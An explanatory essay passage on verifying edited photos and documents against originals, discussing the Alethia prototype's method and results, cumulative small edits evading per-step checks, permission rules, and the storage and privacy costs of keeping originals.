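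A platform could also search its own database of uploads, but false matches become more common as the database grows. Suppose the chance that two unrelated photos match is one in a billion. With N stored photos, the chance that a new photo has at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)ᴺ,

if the comparisons are independent. That is about 0.1% for a million stored photos and 63% for a billion. Gowal and colleagues give this warning about databases of AI-generated pictures, but it applies to originals as well. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but misses more of the heavily edited photos.

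### Alethia

In 2023, researchers combined such a search with a comparison and a set of rules chosen by the photo's owner. Xiao, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *My face, my rules*, call their prototype Alethia and designed it for websites where people post photos of their faces. It works in four steps:

1. The owner registers a photo and chooses which edits to forbid.
2. When someone uploads a photo, the program converts it into a perceptual hash, a 64-bit code that changes little if the picture changes little. It searches the registered photos for similar codes, using both the whole picture and the background alone, and then compares the best matches with the upload in more detail.
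3. If it finds the original, it estimates features such as age and expression in both photos and checks for nine types of edit. These are face swaps and changes to expression, gender appearance, skin tone, hair colour, glasses, age, face shape and brightness.
4. If it detects a forbidden edit, it blocks the upload or asks the owner to review it.

The owner can also set thresholds. By default, the program counts a change in apparent age only if it is at least five years.

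The main test used about 839,000 photos, of which 754,000 were registered originals, 43,000 were new photos and 42,500 were edited ones. Without metadata, the program found the correct original for 97.1% of the edited photos. It wrongly treated 0.46% of the new photos as edits of someone else's. A site with a million new portraits a day would see 4,600 such mistakes daily, and probably more as the database grew.

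The program recognised between 86% and 99% of edits, depending on the type, but it often also reported edits that had not been made. Brightening a photo set off the skin-tone check 35% of the time. An owner who forbids changes to skin tone but allows brighter photos would therefore have many harmless edits blocked.

Xiao and colleagues compared the program with human judgement by asking 99 people which edits they would accept. The program flagged 146 of the 156 edited pictures that participants rejected and passed 219 of the 250 they accepted. However, the participants judged photos of other people and had to imagine the edits on their own faces.

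Simple changes could make the search fail. The program found only 14.9% of the originals after a crop that removed 12% of the face, and only 5.3% after a rotation of five degrees. Storing an extra cropped and rotated copy of each original, one of each, raised both figures to 100%, but the copies had exactly the crop and rotation used in the test. For a rotation of three degrees, the program found 84%.

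Alethia would not have protected Yukari, because none of its nine checks covers clothing. A current vision-language model could probably check clothing by comparing the two photos. But finding the original may have become harder, since many AI editors regenerate the whole picture and sometimes shift or warp it.

Large platforms have since concentrated on a different task, labelling AI content. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, Instagram and TikTok say they rely on marks added by AI tools, and YouTube says it also uses an internal system, which it doesn't describe. X names no method. None of the methods the platforms describe involves finding the original and checking what its owner allows.

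### When the original is false

A faithfulness check relies on the original being sound. If a scientist invented the data in a paper, an accurate summary passes the check and spreads the false result. If someone uploads the White House's altered photo and asks for a tighter crop, the result matches the upload, including the tears. If a program lacks a permission check it needs, a faithful translation into another programming language will lack it too.

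Signatures and watermarks don't solve this. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes that they are evidence of how someone produced a file, but the event and the caption still need independent confirmation. A picture of a receipt may be a harmless template until someone submits it as proof of payment. The recipient would have to check the bank account to detect the lie, because no earlier version of the picture shows whether the money arrived.

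An earlier date doesn't make a version genuine. Noem's photo was reliable for checking Levy Armstrong's expression but not the officer's appearance, because someone had already blurred his face.

Alethia has a similar weakness. A bully could register an edited photo of a classmate and forbid all edits to it before she posts the real one. The program would then treat her own photo as a forbidden edit of the fake. Xiao and colleagues suggest letting her challenge the decision and prove ownership through face recognition, a manual check or a stamp from her camera.

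Camera stamps can fail as well. Nikon added C2PA to its Z6 III camera in August 2025, then suspended it over a signing flaw and revoked all the certificates, according to SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality*. Even if the signing works perfectly, someone could photograph a fake picture on a screen, and the camera would correctly certify that it took the photo.

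### Many small edits

Suppose a checker compares each version of a document with the one before and raises an alarm if more than 2% of the content is lost. An assistant that loses 1.4% with every edit never sets off the alarm, but after 20 edits the share that remains is

0.986²⁰ ≈ 0.75.

Also comparing each version with the first, with a 10% limit on total loss, would raise an alarm at the eighth edit, when about 89% is left. Real losses are less regular, and in DELEGATE-52 most of the damage came in large single drops.

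Small changes in meaning can add up in the same way:

- The drug may help some patients with early disease.
- The drug may help patients with early disease.
- The drug may help patients.
- The drug helps patients.

An editor who compares each version of a sentence only with the previous version might accept every change, even though the last version plainly exaggerates the first.

Comparing only with the first version also turns up the changes the user wanted. After 20 requested edits to a lease, most differences may be intentional. One solution is to keep a list of the changes the user has approved and report only the others. Comparing with the previous version is still useful because it shows which edit introduced a mistake.

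Alethia compares uploads with the registered original, so a bully couldn't avoid its five-year limit by making a face look four years older with each edit. But it misclassified 2.9% of the edited photos without metadata as new originals. If it registered one of those, it could compare later edits with that edited photo instead of the true original, and a bully could make the face look older still without exceeding the limit.

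### Facts that neither version contains

If an assistant updates a lease and the rent changes from £900 to £950, the change may be an error or an increase both sides agreed to, and neither version of the lease shows which. Judging other changes can also require information that is in neither version and that someone has to supply.

| Change | Missing fact | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The rent in a lease goes up | Whether both sides agreed | The landlord and the tenant |
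| A permission check disappears from a program | Whether the developer was authorised to change who has access | The people responsible for the program |
| The dose in a patient's record doubles | Whether a doctor ordered it | The prescribing doctor |
| A photo shows someone in different clothes | Whether that person agreed | The person in the photo |

The checker can't simply take the landlord's word for a higher rent, so it needs a signed agreement or a confirmation from the tenant.

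An operator can record some of these facts in advance. For example, the web shop could specify that a contractor may change the product pages but not the code for invoices. If C is the set of files an edit changed and A is the set the contractor may change, the checker blocks the edit unless

C ⊆ A,

which means that every changed file is on the permitted list. This requires no judgement about what the code does. It also can't show that a permitted change is correct, since an authorised developer may delete a check by accident.

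Alethia's rules supply the same kind of fact for photos, and they need to be personal because people disagree so much about which edits to allow. Of the 99 people surveyed, eight would always allow all 15 types of edit in the survey, and three would never allow any. In a second survey, 11 of 90 participants also cared about who made the edit, and one suggested giving certain friends permission. To apply such a rule, the system would have to identify who was uploading the photo as well as what had changed.

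It isn't always clear whose rules should apply. A wedding photographer may own the copyright in a picture of a guest, and the guest may want different rules for editing it. Xiao and colleagues leave the choice to each platform's terms of service. A platform that always follows the copyright owner could let the photographer approve an edit that humiliates the guest.

### What it costs to keep originals

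Version histories already keep the originals of most code and of Wikipedia articles, but someone has to store the originals of photos. A 64-bit hash takes only 8 bytes, so the hashes of a billion photos would fit in 8 gigabytes. At 3 megabytes each, the photos would need 3 petabytes, or 375,000 times as much. The hashes are enough to find a likely match but not to work out what changed, so Alethia keeps the photos too.

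Checking uploads also takes computing power. Alethia needed about 0.94 seconds for a new photo on a modest server. That server could check about 92,000 photos a day if it handled them one at a time, so a site with 100 million daily uploads would need nearly 1,100 such servers. Better hardware and software would reduce this number considerably.

The loss of privacy is harder to reduce. If a stranger uploads Yukari's photo to an editing app, the app has to keep the photo, probably without her knowledge, to investigate a complaint later. An assistant that edits documents may have to keep medical records, or leases with people's names and addresses. A leak could harm people who never used the service.

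Keeping the original can also defeat the purpose of an edit. When a journalist blurs a protester's face, the stored original still shows it. A C2PA record could reveal it too, if the record includes a small preview of the earlier version. The standard lets people redact parts of a record, but the journalist would have to know that the preview was there. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, describes C2PA as "a New Data Source to Store and Use", and such a source could help someone identify protesters.

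An editing service can avoid most of these problems by comparing the two versions as soon as it makes the edit, then deleting the original. It would still catch a lowered neckline that the user hadn't asked for. But if the check missed the change and the woman in the photo complained a month later, the service would no longer have the original to compare with the edited photo.
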